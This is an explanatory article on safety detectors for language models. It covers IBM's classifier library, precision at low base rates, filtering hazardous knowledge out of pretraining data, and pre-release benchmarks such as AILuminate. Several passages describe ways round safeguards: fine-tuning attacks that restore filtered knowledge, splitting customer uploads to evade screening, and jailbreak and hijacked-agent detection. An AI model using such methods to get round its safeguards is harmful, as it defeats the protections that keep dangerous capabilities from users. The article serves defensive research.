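# Safety detectors at every stage of a language model's life: training data, testing, alignment, live guardrails and log monitoring

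## What is a safety detector, and where in a model's life can it be placed?

A safety detector is a program that reads text and scores how likely it is to be harmful. Developers of large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, need detectors because the models learn from enormous collections of human writing, some of it hateful or dangerous, and can reproduce what they learned. Some users also deliberately ask for harmful material. Most detectors are themselves machine-learning models, usually much smaller than the model they monitor. A few read that model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing text) instead of the text.

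A detector needs little more than text, so a developer can run the same one on training data, test answers or live conversations. Reuse is appealing because good labelled examples of harm are scarce. It is much less clear whether a detector that does well in one of these places also does well in another, or whether several detectors in a row protect better than the best single one.

### From pretraining to stored logs

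A language model's life begins with pretraining. The developer collects a corpus of text, often trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and trains the network to predict each next token. This model can continue any text but makes a poor assistant, so the developer fine-tunes it by training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as questions with good answers. Alignment is the part of this later training that shapes how the model behaves. It commonly uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a human or a program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

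Next, the developer tests the model by sending it thousands of prompts, many of them hostile, and counting the harmful answers. After release, the prompts come from users, and the service may store each exchange (a prompt together with its answer) in a log that the developer can search later. Developers repeat these stages, because they fine-tune the model again after a bad test result and use the logs to create new tests.

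*International AI Safety Report, Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) sorts technical safeguards into three stages: training, deployment and post-deployment monitoring. It lists several places to put a monitor in a deployed system: the hardware, the inputs, the model's internal computations, its chain of thought (the intermediate reasoning that some models write before they answer) and its outputs. The post-deployment stage mostly covers watermarks and other ways to trace AI-generated content. It includes little about detectors that search stored logs, although these do a different job from detectors that block answers live.

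### IBM's library of detectors

An early statement of the idea that one set of detectors can serve the whole life cycle came from IBM Research. Achintalwar, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Detectors for Safe and Reliable LLMs*, describe a library of compact classifiers, each trained to label one kind of harm. In their life-cycle diagram the detectors act as guardrails on a model's output, and their verdicts also flow back to the people who curate the data and tune the model. The library covers ten harms in four groups:

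- Hateful and discriminatory language: explicit hate, implicit hate, stigma attached to a group, and ambiguous gender reference (a pronoun that could point to either of two people).
- Unsuitable content for a setting: violations of social norms, and topics that a particular application has put on a blocklist.
- Untrustworthy information: answers unfaithful to the source they were given, and text written by an AI.
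- Deceptive or dangerous language: covertly unsafe advice, such as lighting a match to find a gas leak, and prompt injections and jailbreaks, which are inputs crafted to make a model ignore its instructions or its safety training.

Not every detector on this list works at every stage. The jailbreak detector works on prompts. The unfaithfulness and gender-ambiguity detectors need the prompt and the answer together, so they are of little use on an ordinary web page in a training corpus. Most of the others work on either a prompt or an answer.

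IBM gathers or generates labelled examples of a harm, then fine-tunes a network like BERT, a text-reading model that Google released in 2018. BERT's base version has 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), according to *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (2019). Achintalwar and colleagues say their own compact models have about 30 million, and report that the smaller design keeps 95% of the accuracy of a BERT-size model while running 7 times faster on an ordinary processor (CPU) and twice as fast on a graphics processor (GPU).

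The design came out of an automated search. In *Neural Architecture Search for Effective Teacher-Student Knowledge Transfer in Language Models*, Trivedi, Udagawa and colleagues (2023) defined 2,400 possible network shapes, briefly trained promising ones to imitate a larger "teacher" network, and rewarded those that imitated it well with little delay. The shape IBM adopted has four layers, while the teacher has twelve. Trivedi and colleagues claim 90% of the teacher's performance rather than 95%, but they used a multilingual teacher and general language tasks. In *Efficient Models for the Detection of Hate, Abuse and Profanity*, Tillmann, Trivedi and Bhattacharjee (2024) timed the finished English hate detector. On a four-core CPU, it took 9.4 milliseconds to produce one verdict, compared with 63.7 for BERT-base. On a GPU, it took 3.9 milliseconds and BERT-base took 9.3. With eight GPUs, the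 small model scored 50 files from a corpus of books in under 10 minutes, while BERT-base needed 33.

The speed gain is best read as a result about the explicit-hate detector, because these figures do not describe the whole library. According to an appendix to the IBM paper, most of the detectors started from ordinary BERT, and the unfaithfulness detector started from an even larger network.

That detector also has the longest record of use. IBM used it to filter the pretraining data for its Granite language models. IBM then used it with the implicit-hate and stigma detectors to monitor live answers in an experimental prompt laboratory with more than 25,000 internal users, some of whom ran into frequent false alarms. IBM also used several detectors to count harmful answers on two in-house benchmarks. The remaining placements are closer to proposals. Tillmann and colleagues sketch how a detector's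 "not hateful" score could serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, and Achintalwar and colleagues describe tracking a model's drift after release as a potential product feature. The library is therefore good evidence that one kind of detector can be used at almost every stage of a model's life, though IBM did not report how much harm any one placement prevented.

### Five families of detector

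IBM's detectors are nearly all of one type. In wider use there are five.

- Word lists and rules flag text that contains listed terms or patterns, as when the developers of *Granite Code Models* (2024) counted hateful, abusive and profane keywords in each code file and dropped the files above a cutoff.
- Small classifiers are networks of perhaps tens or hundreds of millions of parameters that a developer has trained on labelled examples of a harm, IBM's library being a typical case.
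- Guard models are full language models, often with billions of parameters, that a developer has trained to label prompts or answers as safe or unsafe.
- Prompted judges are general language models that grade another model's output because a written instruction asks them to, with no special training for the job.
- Probes are very small classifiers that read the watched model's activations, and the production system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has one as its first stage.

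These families overlap. *SoK* (2025), a survey of defences against jailbreaks, uses only three families and counts detectors that read internal features as classifiers. It says that rules are inexpensive and easy to interpret but miss attacks that match no known pattern. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard falls between a guard model and a judge, because OpenAI trained it for safety labelling but the user supplies a written policy each time. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can still do better. Many services combine families. The guard around the Polish models in *PLLuM* (2025) uses three small classifiers and a keyword engine, and when a classifier flags a problem, the guard can prompt the language model to revise its answer or refuse.

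### Scores, thresholds and errors

A detector usually returns a score between 0 and 1, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a text is flagged as harmful. Tillmann and colleagues give four example sentences. "Those people are very nice indeed" scores 0.0003. With "very bad" in place of "very nice", the score is 0.3588. With "shamelessly bad" it is 0.6120, and with a swear word before "bad" it is 0.9836. The same network flags the last two sentences at a threshold of 0.5, the last three at 0.3, and only the last one at 0.9.

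Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for another. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the detector flags. The false negative rate is the share of harmful items that it misses, and recall is one minus that. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. Papers often combine precision and recall into F1, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which falls sharply if either is low. IBM's implicit-hate detector had a precision of 0.616 and a recall of 0.724 on its main test set, so 38% of its flags were wrong and it missed 28% of the hateful text. Its F1 was 0.665.

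On a second test set, the same detector reached a precision of 1.0. IBM had taken only comments rated high for identity attacks from this collection, so the set had no harmless text that the detector could wrongly flag. On a third set, made up entirely of harmless text, precision and recall were meaningless. Precision depends on the mix of text being tested as well as on the detector.

### Delay and computing cost

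Latency is the time between submitting an item to the detector and getting its result, and throughput is the number of items or tokens the detector processes per second. Scoring items in large batches increases throughput, but it also increases latency when items have to wait for a batch to fill. Overhead is the computation that detection adds, as a share of the computation used by the guarded model or the training run.

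Two rules of thumb cover most of the arithmetic on cost. For a network of P parameters and a text of D tokens,

reading costs about 2 × P × D operations, and

training costs about 6 × P × D operations.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) stated both per token, and EleutherAI's *Transformer Math* writes them in the form above. To process a token, the network multiplies by each weight once and adds the result once, which makes two operations per weight. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to change the network. As *CWM* (2025) explains, that pass takes about twice as much computation because it computes gradients for both the weights and the inputs. This adds about four operations per weight, bringing the total to about six.

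The rules imply that a detector adds a smaller share of compute in training than in live service. Suppose a 30-million-parameter detector reads the whole training corpus of a 30-billion-parameter model once. The detector uses 2 operations per parameter per token and training uses 6, so the detector adds about 0.03% to the training compute. In live service the guarded model also uses only 2, so the detector adds 0.1%. An 8-billion-parameter guard model would add 9% in training and 27% in live service.

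These rules estimate the number of operations, which doesn't translate directly into running time. The first rule also leaves out the table that turns tokens into vectors, which makes up much of a tiny network, and the extra work of relating tokens to one another in long texts. Based on the published dimensions, IBM's small detector has about 9 million weights inside its layers and BERT-base has about 85 million. The small detector therefore does nearly 10 times less arithmetic, but Tillmann and colleagues measured a speed-up of 6.8 on the CPU and only 2.4 on the GPU. A detector that writes out its reasoning before its verdict also needs compute for every token it writes. OpenAI runs such a model on its own services, and reports in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* that safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches.

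### What happens when harm is rare

The base rate is the share of all items that are harmful. In ordinary traffic it can be so low that even a very good detector's alarms are mostly false.

If a service handles 10 million exchanges a day and 1 in 100,000 is harmful, it has 100 harmful exchanges a day. A detector with 90% recall catches 90 of them. If its false positive rate is 0.05%, it also flags about 5,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless ones. About 5,090 exchanges are then flagged each day, and 90 of those flags are correct, which is a precision of about 1.8%.

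*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of language models, uses the general formula. With base rate b, recall r and false positive rate f,

precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f).

Raising recall to 100% in the example would lift precision only to just under 2%. At a given base rate, precision depends on the ratio r / f, which *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) analyses for tools that predict violent re-arrest. For half of all flags to be right, the ratio must reach (1 − b) / b, whatever kind of detector it is. In the example that is about 100,000, but the detector's ratio is 1,800. To reach 100,000 at 90% recall, its false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0009%, or nine false flags per million harmless exchanges. The paper estimates a ratio of just 4.3 for COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts. Among defendants of whom 17.3% are re-arrested for violence, that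 ratio still gives a precision of about 47%.

Counting flags is also a bad way to measure how much harm there is. The service above has 100 harmful exchanges and 5,090 flags, so a dashboard that counted flags would overstate the problem by a factor of about 51. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) derives the same effect for language models that label content on a platform. When violations are rare, the relative error is roughly f / b, and recall barely affects it.

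*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an earlier Anthropic guardrail raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations sampled from live traffic, or about 19 more refusals. If all 19 conversations were harmless and the rate held per exchange, the example service would see 38,000 false flags a day and a precision near 0.2%. A sample of 5,000 is too small to establish a false positive rate of 0.05%, because at that rate it would contain only two or three false flags.

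The usual summary statistic, AUROC, does not show any of this. It is the chance that a detector scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested detectors meant to spot when an attacker has taken over an agent (a language model that acts through software tools). One had an AUROC of 0.879, but at a threshold set for 80% recall, with 2% of runs under attack, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. At an attack rate of 0.1%, its estimated precision was 0.4%. Precision also depended on the kind of harmless runs in the test. At the 2% rate, it was 11.7% when they were plainly benign and 3.9% when they were all hard cases.

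A detector with 1.8% precision is still useful. It has narrowed 10 million exchanges down to 5,090 and raised the share of harmful ones from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 57. A more expensive detector, or a person, can then check the exchanges it flagged.

### Five placements compared

The harm a wrong flag does depends on what happens next. If a filter with a false positive rate of 0.05% removes one in every 2,000 harmless training documents, the model will probably be no worse. At the same rate, a guardrail checking 10 million live exchanges a day would refuse reasonable requests from 5,000 people. If the detector searched the logs of those exchanges instead, reading the flagged ones would take about 85 hours at a minute each. If the operator suspended accounts without that reading, it would punish some 55 innocent users for every guilty one.

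The base rate of harmful text also depends on where the detector is placed. Testers choose prompts to provoke harm, so harmful answers are far more common in a test than in ordinary traffic, and a detector's precision will look higher in the test than it would in ordinary traffic. Achintalwar and colleagues argue that a miss is worse than a false alarm when the detector serves as a guardrail, because the user may see the harmful text. Their argument applies only to the guardrail row of the table below.

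| Placement | What the detector reads | How much of it | Who waits | What follows a flag | Cost of a false positive | Cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Documents, before pretraining or fine-tuning | The whole corpus, usually once | No user; the training run starts later | The developer drops or edits the document | Useful text lost; the model may know less | The model learns from harmful text |
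| Alignment | Answers the model writes during training | Every answer that needs a score | The training run | The answer earns a lower reward | The model learns to avoid harmless subjects | The model earns reward for harm the detector cannot see |
| Testing before release | Answers to chosen test prompts | Typically thousands of answers | The developers | The risk score rises; they may retrain or delay | A safe model looks dangerous | A dangerous model looks safe and ships |
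| Live guardrail | Prompts, answers, sometimes activations | Every exchange | The user, if the answer is held back for the verdict | The service blocks or rewrites the answer, or asks a stronger detector | A refusal for a reasonable request | Harmful text reaches the user |
| Log monitoring | Stored exchanges, alone or in series | All of them or a sample, on a schedule | Nobody | A person reviews; the operator may suspend an account or add a test | Reviewers' time, an inflated count of harm, perhaps a wrongful suspension | Abuse goes on unnoticed |

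## How can a detector screen a whole training corpus?

A web corpus for pretraining can hold hundreds of millions of documents. No user is waiting for a verdict, so which detector a developer can use depends on throughput and total computing cost. Suppose a corpus has 410 million documents and a language-model judge needs two seconds for each. One GPU would take 26 years to screen them, and 80 GPUs would take about four months. IBM's small hate detector takes 3.9 milliseconds per verdict, so 80 GPUs could finish in under six hours.

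Wrongly dropping a useful document is also easier to fix than letting a harmful one through. The developer can train the model on the dropped document later. Removing knowledge from a finished model (unlearning) is harder, because the model tends to regain it after a little further training. The dependable remedy is to train a new model on a cleaner corpus. Filter designers therefore accept many false positives.

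### A keyword list, then a classifier

Several large developers have mentioned filtering harmful content from their pretraining data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that none had given precise details of what they removed or how well it worked. Their team, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, published its own filter in full. The team wanted a language model that didn't know the biology that could help someone build a weapon. As a safer stand-in for that knowledge, they used WMDP-Bio, a public benchmark of expert-written multiple-choice questions on related topics such as virology methods. The benchmark comes with 24,453 research papers on those topics and 66,360 on general biology.

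The filter works in three steps.

1. **Build a blocklist.** Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, read 15,231 of the papers on the unwanted topics and picked out scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. In a second pass it checked that each term pointed to biological risk on its own. The team then kept only terms that were concentrated enough in those papers, which left 6,178.
2. **Search every document.** A simple program looks for the terms. A document with fewer than two of them stays in the corpus with no further check. This cleared 91.58% of the 410 million pretraining documents and left about 35 million.
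3. **Classify the rest.** ModernBERT-Large, a 395-million-parameter successor to BERT, reads the remaining documents in chunks and scores each chunk. If any chunk scores above the threshold, the whole document goes.

The blocklist is so broad, with terms like "coronaviruses", "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine", that an ordinary article about a flu season could easily contain two of them. On a test set of research papers, rewritten papers and web documents, the list caught 98% of the unwanted documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were unwanted. The test set was harder than real traffic because all its web documents had already matched the list. The 98% may overstate how much the list catches, because many of the test documents came from the same collection of papers as the terms.

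O'Brien and colleagues worried that a classifier trained on scientific papers would miss the same knowledge in a lecture transcript or a news story, so they had a smaller Llama model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles. They also added web documents to the training data that the blocklist had flagged and Llama 3.3 70B had labeled.

The threshold was 0.0105, so the classifier drops a document if it gives any chunk more than about a 1% chance of being unwanted. This removed 4.96% of documents from the annealing data, a smaller, more scientific collection for the last phase of pretraining. A threshold of 0.5 would have removed 2.02%.

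### What the filter cost

O'Brien and colleagues put the cost of the whole filter at 0.83% of training compute. Their estimate starts with the training run itself, which had 6.86 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens:

8.32 × 6.86 billion × 550 billion ≈ 3.14 × 10²² operations.

The usual multiplier is 6, but they measured 8.32, mainly because their training run recalculated some intermediate results to save memory. They then added up the computation that the filter needed.

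| Job | Operations | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Labels from Llama 3.3 70B | 4.45 × 10¹⁹ | 0.14% |
| Synthetic examples from Llama | 1.33 × 10²⁰ | 0.42% |
| Training the classifier | 6.08 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02% |
| Classifying pretraining documents | 6.92 × 10¹⁹ | 0.22% |
| Classifying annealing documents | 7.77 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02% |
| Total | 2.62 × 10²⁰ | 0.83% |

Preparing the classifier took about 70% of this compute, and a developer could reuse the classifier on another corpus. Running it on the flagged documents took only 0.25% of training compute. In this cascade, the classifier reads only the documents that the blocklist passes on, so the compute for that step depends mostly on how many there are. Running the classifier on the whole corpus would have taken about 1.4% of training compute, by the rule of 2 operations per parameter per token.

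The estimate leaves out the keyword search, which runs on ordinary processors and takes very little compute. It is also lower because it uses a high multiplier for training, 8.32. With a multiplier of 6, the filter's share would be 1.16%. The share would be smaller for a larger model trained on the same corpus, because the filter's work would stay the same.

The number of operations is also a poor guide to what the GPUs cost to rent. The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 GPUs, or 2,880 GPU-hours if the team held all of them throughout. That is 18% of the roughly 15,632 GPU-hours that one training run took. Some of the GPUs were probably idle while other processors searched for keywords and moved files, but a developer who copies the design would still have to budget for those hours.

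### What the filtered models knew

The team trained a series of 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of annealing data. For some models, it filtered the data with the blocklist alone, dropping every document that contained two or more listed terms. For others, it also used the classifier, in one phase or both. The 0.83% figure applies to using the blocklist and classifier together in both phases. The team trained the filtered models on as many tokens as the unfiltered one.

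Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, while random guessing scores 25%. The team therefore removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. It also ran a version that never shows the model the options side by side and instead checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability.

| Filter in pretraining | Filter in annealing | Multiple choice | Options hidden | General knowledge |
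|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Both stages | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Both stages | Blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

Every filtered model scored about as well as guessing when the answer options were hidden. On multiple-choice questions, they kept roughly half of their advantage over guessing, perhaps because they had learned general tricks for such tests.

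The blocklist provided nearly all of the protection. Adding the classifier hardly changed what the models knew about the unwanted topics; it mainly returned harmless documents to the corpus. The general-knowledge column suggests that this helped, but the evidence is weak. More than half of the gain from using both stages throughout comes from LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can guess the last word of a passage. One filtered model beat the unfiltered model on that test by 7 points, though there is no obvious reason why removing virology papers would improve the score. Differences of this size may be mostly random variation between training runs.

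### Anthropic's filter, and a misleading test score

Anthropic tried the same idea on a wider target, knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared five kinds of detector:

- a string match that measures how densely a document mentions names from a list of dangerous items;
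- FastText, a very cheap classifier that looks at words and pairs of words;
- a comparison of two language models, one of which has studied weapons text, that flags a document if the specialist predicts it much more easily;
- a small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples;
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, prompted with a written policy.

The team had no labelled documents to test these detectors on, so it generated some. A version of Sonnet that doesn't refuse requests wrote the harmful documents by answering WMDP questions, and ordinary Sonnet wrote the harmless ones by answering school and college science questions. The prompted Sonnet had the highest F1, at 0.96, and the small fine-tuned model was second at 0.94.

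Scanning the whole corpus with Sonnet would have taken far too much compute. Anthropic has not published Sonnet's size, but as a rule of thumb, a detector as large as the model being trained adds a third to the training compute, and one three times as large doubles it. A gain of 0.02 in F1 did not justify that much extra compute, so the small model scanned the corpus.

Chen and colleagues then trained pairs of models, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data, with the same number of examples in each. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% relative reduction, because a model that guesses would still score 25%:

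- advantage over guessing without the filter: 33.7 − 25 = 8.7 points
- advantage over guessing with the filter: 30.8 − 25 = 5.8 points
- reduction: (8.7 − 5.8) / 8.7 ≈ 33%

Subtracting the guessing score is reasonable, but it makes a drop of 2.9 points look large as a percentage. Each accuracy has an error of ±0.4 points, and if those are independent standard errors, the reduction could easily be anywhere from 28% to 39%. The team also tried several thresholds, and this result comes from one of them. On the same scale, the filters in *Deep Ignorance* cut the advantage over guessing by 35% to 50% on multiple-choice questions, though with different models and a narrower subject.

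The filter did not noticeably harm the model's prose, code, general knowledge or natural science at that threshold. The results for mathematics were noisier. When the team made the filter more aggressive, performance in chemistry and biology fell first.

The team also built a two-step filter, with the small classifier first and the prompted Sonnet second. The resulting model did slightly better on weapons questions than a model trained with no filter. This was surprising because Sonnet had the best test score, so the two-step filter should have been more accurate.

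Chen and colleagues suggest that the problem lay in the test documents. A detector that works very well on tidy answers to exam questions may work poorly on forum threads or scanned manuals, which look very different. They also suspect that a written policy cannot capture everything that a classifier learns from labelled examples. The two-step structure may have made things worse. If the second step reviews only what the first has flagged, it can't catch harmful documents that the first missed. It can only return flagged documents to the corpus, and each time it does so by mistake, a harmful document goes back in.

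The second-stage classifier in *Deep Ignorance* did no such damage. It had trained on thousands of real web documents that the first stage had flagged, the kind of text it would have to judge. This may be the most useful practical difference between the two projects, although neither tested it directly.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Both projects keep or drop whole documents. A long article about farming may contain one paragraph on a dangerous virus, so the filter must either drop the whole article or keep the paragraph. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removes individual tokens instead. The models were too small to learn anything dangerous, so Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology.

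Filtering individual tokens might remove less harmless text than dropping whole documents. Only about 23% of the documents in the corpus had no medical tokens. A document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only half of the tokens in those were medical, so dropping them removed as much harmless text as medical text.

There are two ways to filter a token. Loss masking leaves the medical word in the model's input, but the model is not trained to predict it. Removal also replaces the word with a placeholder, so the word never appears in the input.

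The classifier needs a label for every token, and such labels aren't readily available. Rathi and Radford got them from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into features, many with a recognisable subject. They found 600 medical features in Google's Gemma 2 9B. They labelled a token medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated any of them, so that a phrase like "insert the catheter" is labelled as a whole. Running Gemma over an entire corpus would take too much compute, so they used the labels to train a smaller classifier.

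That classifier joins two small language models, one reading left to right and the other right to left, because a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or to computing depending on the words around it. A pair with 122 million parameters in total reached an F1 of 0.880, compared with 0.812 for ModernBERT-Large, which is three times the size. A larger pair reached 0.894. Unlike the classifier in *Deep Ignorance*, this classifier has to read every token. By the usual rules for estimating compute, the 122-million-parameter pair would add about 2% to the training compute of a 1.8-billion-parameter model and less than 0.1% to that of a 70-billion-parameter model.

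To compare the two approaches, Rathi and Radford trained 521-million-parameter models at many filtering thresholds, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. They measured each model's loss, which is higher when the model predicts text less well. For the same increase in loss on medical text, token filtering raised loss on biology text less than the other approach did.

The gap grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with token removal was as bad at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less compute. For document filtering, the factor was about 30. The 7,000 figure needs some caution because it seems to come from extending a trend line beyond the models trained. The smallest of these used roughly 900 times less compute than the largest.

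The filtered models scored about as well as random guessing on two medical exams. When asked how adults get botulism, one named bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. Filtering barely changed scores on science and humanities questions, apart from a small loss in biology.

The document classifier had a higher F1 than the token classifier (0.941 against 0.894) but made the worse filter. The first score is computed over documents and the second over tokens, so comparing them is little help in choosing a filter. When Rathi and Radford compared token classifiers with one another, the more accurate ones made better filters.

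Flipping labels at random made filtering much less effective, even when it raised the error rate only slightly. But a developer can compensate for a weak classifier by lowering its threshold, so that it removes nearly all of the medical text along with a good deal of harmless text. A large enough model can still learn the harmless subjects from what remains, though it will perform somewhat worse on every subject.

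Token classifiers were also only slightly worse when each token took the label of its whole sentence or document. When a tiny model supplied the labels, a larger token classifier learned to outperform that model, but a larger document classifier did not. The labels can therefore be coarse, as long as the trained classifier catches nearly everything it is meant to catch.

Timing matters as well. Starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective.

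### How long does the ignorance last?

Anyone can download an open-weight model and fine-tune it, so filtering its training data is a lasting safeguard only if the missing knowledge is hard to restore. The evidence on this is mixed.

O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the unwanted papers. The attack was well targeted because the benchmark's questions came from papers in that collection. The filtered models still resisted it substantially, and for more than ten times longer than models protected by methods applied after pretraining.

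*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) reports much less reassuring results. Glarou and Jaggi removed the most medical 20% of a corpus and trained models of up to about 1 billion parameters on the rest. They then fine-tuned these models on articles from PubMed, a database of medical research, and counted how many tokens each needed to predict unseen PubMed text as well as an unfiltered model. At 1 billion parameters, a model trained with document filtering caught up after 0.10 million tokens, about the length of a short novel, and one trained with token filtering caught up after 0.23 million.

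That is about 3,000 times less than the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*. The models were smaller and the subject was broader, but the largest difference is probably what the two teams measured. A model can get better at predicting medical articles by picking up their vocabulary and stock phrases, which takes little text, but to answer an exam question it needs the particular fact. Rathi and Radford also measured the prediction of medical text, and they too found that document filtering was only modestly harder to undo than unlearning. Undoing filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing unlearning, and undoing token removal took 13 times as many.

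A filtered model regains fluency quickly but seems to regain facts slowly. A convincing test would measure both in the same filtered model at several billion parameters. Until someone does that, the claim of resistance is best limited to factual questions in a narrow field.

Even there it has limits, because 300 million tokens is not a lot, as O'Brien and colleagues point out. Their attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and someone who can do that can probably train for longer. They expect the main obstacle to be getting good data, since making the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000.

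Glarou and Jaggi propose DETER, a method that makes the removed knowledge even harder to relearn. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it uses the removed documents for one step that makes the model worse at predicting medical text. At 1 billion parameters, the resulting model needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. General performance barely changed, though performance on biology fell somewhat more than with filtering alone.

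DETER needs a more accurate detector than ordinary filtering does, because its false positives do more harm. An ordinary filter that wrongly flags a biology paper only removes that paper from training, but if the paper ends up among the documents used for suppression, training pushes the model to get biology wrong. 2.09 million tokens is still only 0.01% of the model's pretraining data.

### What a filter cannot remove

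A filtered model can still use information that a user includes in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the abstract along with each question. An assistant that can search the web could find such passages itself, so filtering has to be combined with other defences. A company that runs its own model may even find this weakness useful, because it could connect trusted users to a database of sensitive biology and leave everyone else with the filtered model.

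Filtering by topic also removes much useful knowledge, because the science behind a vaccine, for example, overlaps with the science behind a weapon. Rathi and Radford call filtering a blunt instrument for this reason. Their classifier finds text about a subject, which only roughly matches the text that teaches a model a dangerous skill. They suggest releasing a filtered model to the public and an unfiltered one to vetted users, so the hard decision becomes who gets access instead of what to filter.

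Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested a pair of 1.7-billion-parameter models from Maini and colleagues, one of them trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning, and it was much easier to corrupt with a prompt full of examples of bad answers. They hypothesise that this is because detailed scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, while rudeness or a willingness to help with a crime needs no special knowledge. If they are right, a hate detector like the one IBM used on its Granite corpus will change a model's behaviour less than a biology filter changes its knowledge.

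### Screening the data that customers upload

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own examples. The company can run a detector over each upload before training begins. A 70-billion-parameter judge could read 100,000 tokens in well under a minute of GPU time, so the company can use the kind of detector that was too expensive for Anthropic's corpus. But a false positive does more harm here, because it turns away a paying customer. Any filter for medical text, for example, would flag a hospital's legitimate training data.

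The results on relearning show how hard this job is. An upload of 100,000 tokens is small, and a customer could split it into several smaller ones. The text may also be harmless. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, the models trained on filtered data still lacked the harmful knowledge. But the protection from circuit breaking, a safeguard added after pretraining that scrambles the model's processing of harmful text, quickly wore off. A detector would have correctly let those articles through. A company that sells fine-tuning therefore has to test the fine-tuned model as well as the uploaded data.

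## How do detectors turn a model's answers into a risk score before release?

After training a model, a developer needs to know how often it gives harmful answers, and whether it does so less often than the previous version. To find out, the developer sends it a fixed set of prompts, stores the answers and runs a detector over each one. The share of answers the detector flags is the harm rate.

If the detector flags k of n answers, the harm rate is q = k / n, and its standard error is

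√(q × (1 − q) / n).

If a detector flags 600 of 12,000 answers, the rate is 5% with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 4.6% to 5.4%. With only 1,000 answers, it would run from about 3.6% to 6.4%. This calculation assumes that the prompts are independent and that the detector is always right. If many prompts are rewordings of the same question, the interval is too narrow.

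Because test prompts provoke far more harm than ordinary ones, an operator has to get the harm rate in real traffic from stored logs.

### Two early benchmarks from IBM

IBM used its small detectors to score answers to two in-house benchmarks. AttaQ consists of provocative questions, and SocialStigmaQA tests for bias against stigmatised groups. This method needs no list of correct answers, so IBM could use the same detectors to score answers to any other benchmark.

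Achintalwar and colleagues prefer small detectors to large judges for this job. Many of them run without a GPU, and IBM knows exactly which data it trained them on. A large judge costs more to run and may have undocumented biases.

But when IBM compared the small detectors' classifications of model answers with labels from people or AI judges, the detectors did badly on long answers, because most of their training examples were short. They also did badly on intricate, evasive answers, especially from wordy and heavily aligned models like Llama 2. If such a detector gives different scores to a model that writes long answers and one that writes short answers, part of the difference may come from the detector's mistakes.

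### How AILuminate tests a model

AILuminate is a much larger benchmark from MLCommons, a nonprofit with university and company representatives on its board. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, describe version 1.0, which covers 12 categories of hazard:

- Physical hazards: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons such as nerve gas.
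- Non-physical hazards: non-violent crimes, hate, defamation, and violations of privacy or intellectual property.
- Contextual hazards, which are acceptable in some applications: sexual content, and specialised advice on health, money, law or elections.

The official test has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each category. MLCommons keeps them secret so that developers can't train on them, and it offers a practice set of the same size. Some prompts imitate a naive user who asks for something harmful, and others imitate a user who knows a few tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. None imitate an expert attacker who adapts to the model's answers, and every conversation is a single prompt with a single answer.

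A written standard defines what counts as a violation in the model's answer, not in the prompt. For example, medical advice passes if it comes with a disclaimer, even if the advice is wrong. A character in a story may urge an accomplice to rob a bank, but the assistant may not urge the user to rob one.

The detector is an ensemble, a group of models whose verdicts a program combines into one. Some are guard models that MLCommons fine-tuned for the benchmark, and others are prompted judges. For the fine-tuning data, three people labelled each answer and the majority decided. MLCommons could also adjust how cautious each model is by using the entropy of its verdict,

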